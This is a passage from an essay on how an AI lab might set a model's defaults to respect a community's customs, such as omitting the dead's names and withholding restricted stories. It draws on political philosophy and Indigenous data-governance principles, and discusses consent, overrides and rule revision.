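OpenAI's limit on localization protects facts, so a model following it could not claim ignorance when asked who died. It could probably still draft a notice for "the schoolteacher from the lower village", since everyone who needs to know will understand who is meant. The explanatory sentence in the rule extends OpenAI's practice of telling users when the law has forced it to omit something. OpenAI does not promise to do this when the omission is due to custom, but users can't object to an omission they don't know about.

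A more serious conflict arises if the raters report that a stranger should never mention bleeding to a pregnant woman. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information, and a woman who describes heavy bleeding needs to be told to get help immediately. The local norm can still affect the wording, and a midwife could suggest a phrase that is both clear and decent. If a male relative asks about the same woman, the norm may be a good reason for the model to reveal less.

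It generally seems reasonable for local norms to determine how the model phrases things and what it volunteers, but not whether people can get information they need to stay safe. The laboratory should be wary of calling too many rules "general". OpenAI's participants disagreed with its Spec most often about politics, sex and pseudoscience, where many of its general rules may reflect the views of the people who wrote them. If raters object to one of these rules, the staff should pass the objection to whoever maintains the specification, even if the rule stays in force in the meantime.

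### Members who disagree

A custom can also conflict with what some members of the community want. In *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994), the legal philosopher Leslie Green argued that if minorities deserve protection because a majority can override their interests, then minorities within those minorities deserve it for the same reason. A gay member of a small religious community, for instance, is outnumbered both in the country and in the community. Green did not think the freedom to leave was enough, because people don't choose the families, languages and religions they grow up in and may lose a great deal by leaving them. Green warned that a liberal society could become "a mosaic of tyrannies" if it didn't protect internal minorities.

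The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made a related argument in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). Many of the customs that communities want to preserve concern marriage, children and the home, and these often give men control over women. Special rights for the group can then strengthen the men who speak for it. Okin added that consulting older women may not solve this, because some of them enforce the same customs, and that younger women need to take part in any negotiation. The laboratory could follow this advice by asking women in their twenties, as well as an elder, whether the model may discuss a woman's pregnancy with a male relative.

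Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, defended letting communities run their own affairs in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He based this on individual freedom of association rather than on a special right belonging to groups, which change over time and have internal divisions. He argued that if people may live together on terms they accept, outsiders have no authority to impose better ones, as long as members are free to leave. He also thought it dangerous to let a central authority correct every community it considers unjust. Okin later replied that leaving is hardest for those who most need to, such as girls with little schooling who marry young.

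Kukathas's argument gives a distant company good reason not to discard a custom just because its staff find it illiberal, but it does not follow that the company should enforce the custom. An elder may scold a nephew for writing a dead uncle's name, but elders have never been able to stop him from writing it at home. A model that refused to write the name would have that power, though the community never decided to grant it.

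The dispute is easier to settle for a model than for a state, because a user can sometimes override a default with one sentence, while someone who leaves a community may lose their family and livelihood. For the name, a default that users can override follows the custom without forcing it on anyone. This works only if overriding it is private, so a council or radio station that runs the service should not be able to see which users asked for the name.

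An override does not work when the harm falls on other people. Retelling the ceremonial story at one member's request would expose something that others hold in common, so the model should keep declining. The member can still tell the story personally.

### Consent and refusal

The four raters can agree to share their own opinions, but the customs they describe belong to other people too. Indigenous organizations and researchers have developed principles for this situation. The best known are the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under them, a community should benefit from the use of its data and have authority over that use. Anyone who works with the data must be able to show how their work helps the community, and must consider harm to future generations as well as to living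 people.

The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, which kept its recordings from technology companies, wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The licence treats the broadcaster as a guardian with duties to the people recorded, not as an owner who may sell the recordings. Users must respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and return any benefits to Māori people. An ordinary open licence would give a large company the same terms as a village school, although the company could profit far more from the recordings. Marivate mentions both frameworks along with two African ones, Esethu and the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, and notes that such arrangements take time and trust, which slows the expansion of language technology. A laboratory with 40 hours of raters' time could easily spend longer negotiating than collecting ratings.

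Some Indigenous people want a much earlier decision, about whether their languages should be in AI models at all. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (October 2026), an article from a publication on linguistic anthropology and AI, describes this debate in Mexico. The Ayuujk linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil says communities themselves should decide whether they need AI, given the water, energy and minerals it consumes. Marco Martínez, an Ayuujk activist, disputes that a language revives once a machine has learned it, arguing that revival depends on planning and on parents passing the language to their children. In May 2026, 15 digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol met in Chiapas to discuss whether and how to engage with AI.

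These are the views of particular activists and scholars, who do not simply oppose technology. Aguilar Gil writes that if digital tools were common property with fair access, nobody would dispute including Indigenous languages, since all languages have an equal right to be used everywhere. She also criticizes states that encourage storytelling apps in these languages but not systems for healthcare or the courts. A laboratory that responded by withdrawing health information but keeping folk tales would repeat what she objects to.

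International bodies have moved towards this position without making it binding. UNESCO, Microsoft and the research organization The GovLab held a meeting in New York on 22 September, the day after the language coalition announced its goal. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports the meeting's conclusions that there should be data commons, in which communities set the conditions for access to their data, and that communities should have decision-making power instead of mere inclusion. A related programme will train five or six Indigenous-led initiatives over six months.

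### If the model already speaks the language

By the time a community refuses, a model may already have learned its language from public web pages. The laboratory's options then depend on what the community is refusing.

If a community refuses to supply anything more, the developer can fully respect that by ending text collection and rater recruitment, deleting the ratings it holds if the community asks, and removing the language from any list of those it supports. Staff should not treat the community's later silence as approval of the existing default.

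Keeping the language out of the next model is harder. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 billion web pages in a training collection are in the language, and a language-detection program finds 95% of them but wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other pages. Filtering would remove 9,500 pages in the language and about 100,000 that aren't, many of them probably in closely related languages that have little text. The 500 pages the program missed could still teach the model something. Manuscripts, recordings and ratings are much easier to exclude, because the laboratory knows where it got them.

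A community's refusal is hardest to respect when it covers the model's use of the language. The laboratory could have the model reply in another language, but that would shut out members who want the service, including those who speak only the community's language. It would also raise Green's question again, since whoever announced the refusal may not speak for those members. A fair compromise might be to let the model answer people who write to it in the language, while the laboratory stops promoting or improving the model's ability to use it. The model should still give urgent safety information, decline to retell restricted material, and tell users who ask that the community has not approved its use of the language. This falls short of what some communities would want, and the laboratory should tell them so plainly.

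### Changing the rule

If the community wants a rule, the first version will probably be wrong somewhere. OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, so a six-month review would fit its current pace. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The staff therefore need to update the text and, after every change, test the model's behavior with new questions from the raters.

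The first evidence comes from people using the model. Suppose that in six months they ask for 200 funeral notices, 160 for readers on the near side of the river and 40 for readers across it. On the near side, where the model leaves the name out, users ask for it in six cases, or about 4%. Across the river, where the model asks first, they want it in 24 cases, or 60%. Both results support keeping the rule, because asking is still the best option across the river when 40% want the name left out. If 36 of the 40 had wanted the name, the rule would need to change so that the model includes it for readers there without asking.

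The figure for the near side is less reliable, because people who disliked the omission may have typed the name in themselves or stopped using the model. If one radio announcer requested most of the notices, the 200 requests provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

Some complaints need a faster response than others. If someone reports that the model has revealed part of a restricted story, the staff should block it the same day and investigate afterwards. A complaint that the model left a name out can wait a week while the staff phone two people in that district. People can complain about a rule only if they know it exists. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a hope for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", which in this community would start with the notice on local radio.

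New raters should change the rule most. If a second person from across the river independently confirms the fourth rater's account, the model can stop asking and write the name for readers there, but if that person contradicts it, the model should keep asking. Raters from other groups, such as teenagers or people who can't read, may reveal exceptions to the custom that nobody has mentioned.

The rule will gradually contaminate this evidence. After a year of notices without names, some people may consider the omission normal because the model does it, and the next model may learn it from those notices. The staff should ask new raters what their families did before the model arrived, and give more weight to answers about that period.

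The staff also have to decide what happens if they miss the review date. If the rule lapsed, the model would go back to printing names, which three of the four raters rejected. It is better for the model to ask the user whether to print names until someone reviews the rule. Each new version should give its date and the reason for the change, and the old versions should stay public, so that a person who objected can see whether anything changed.
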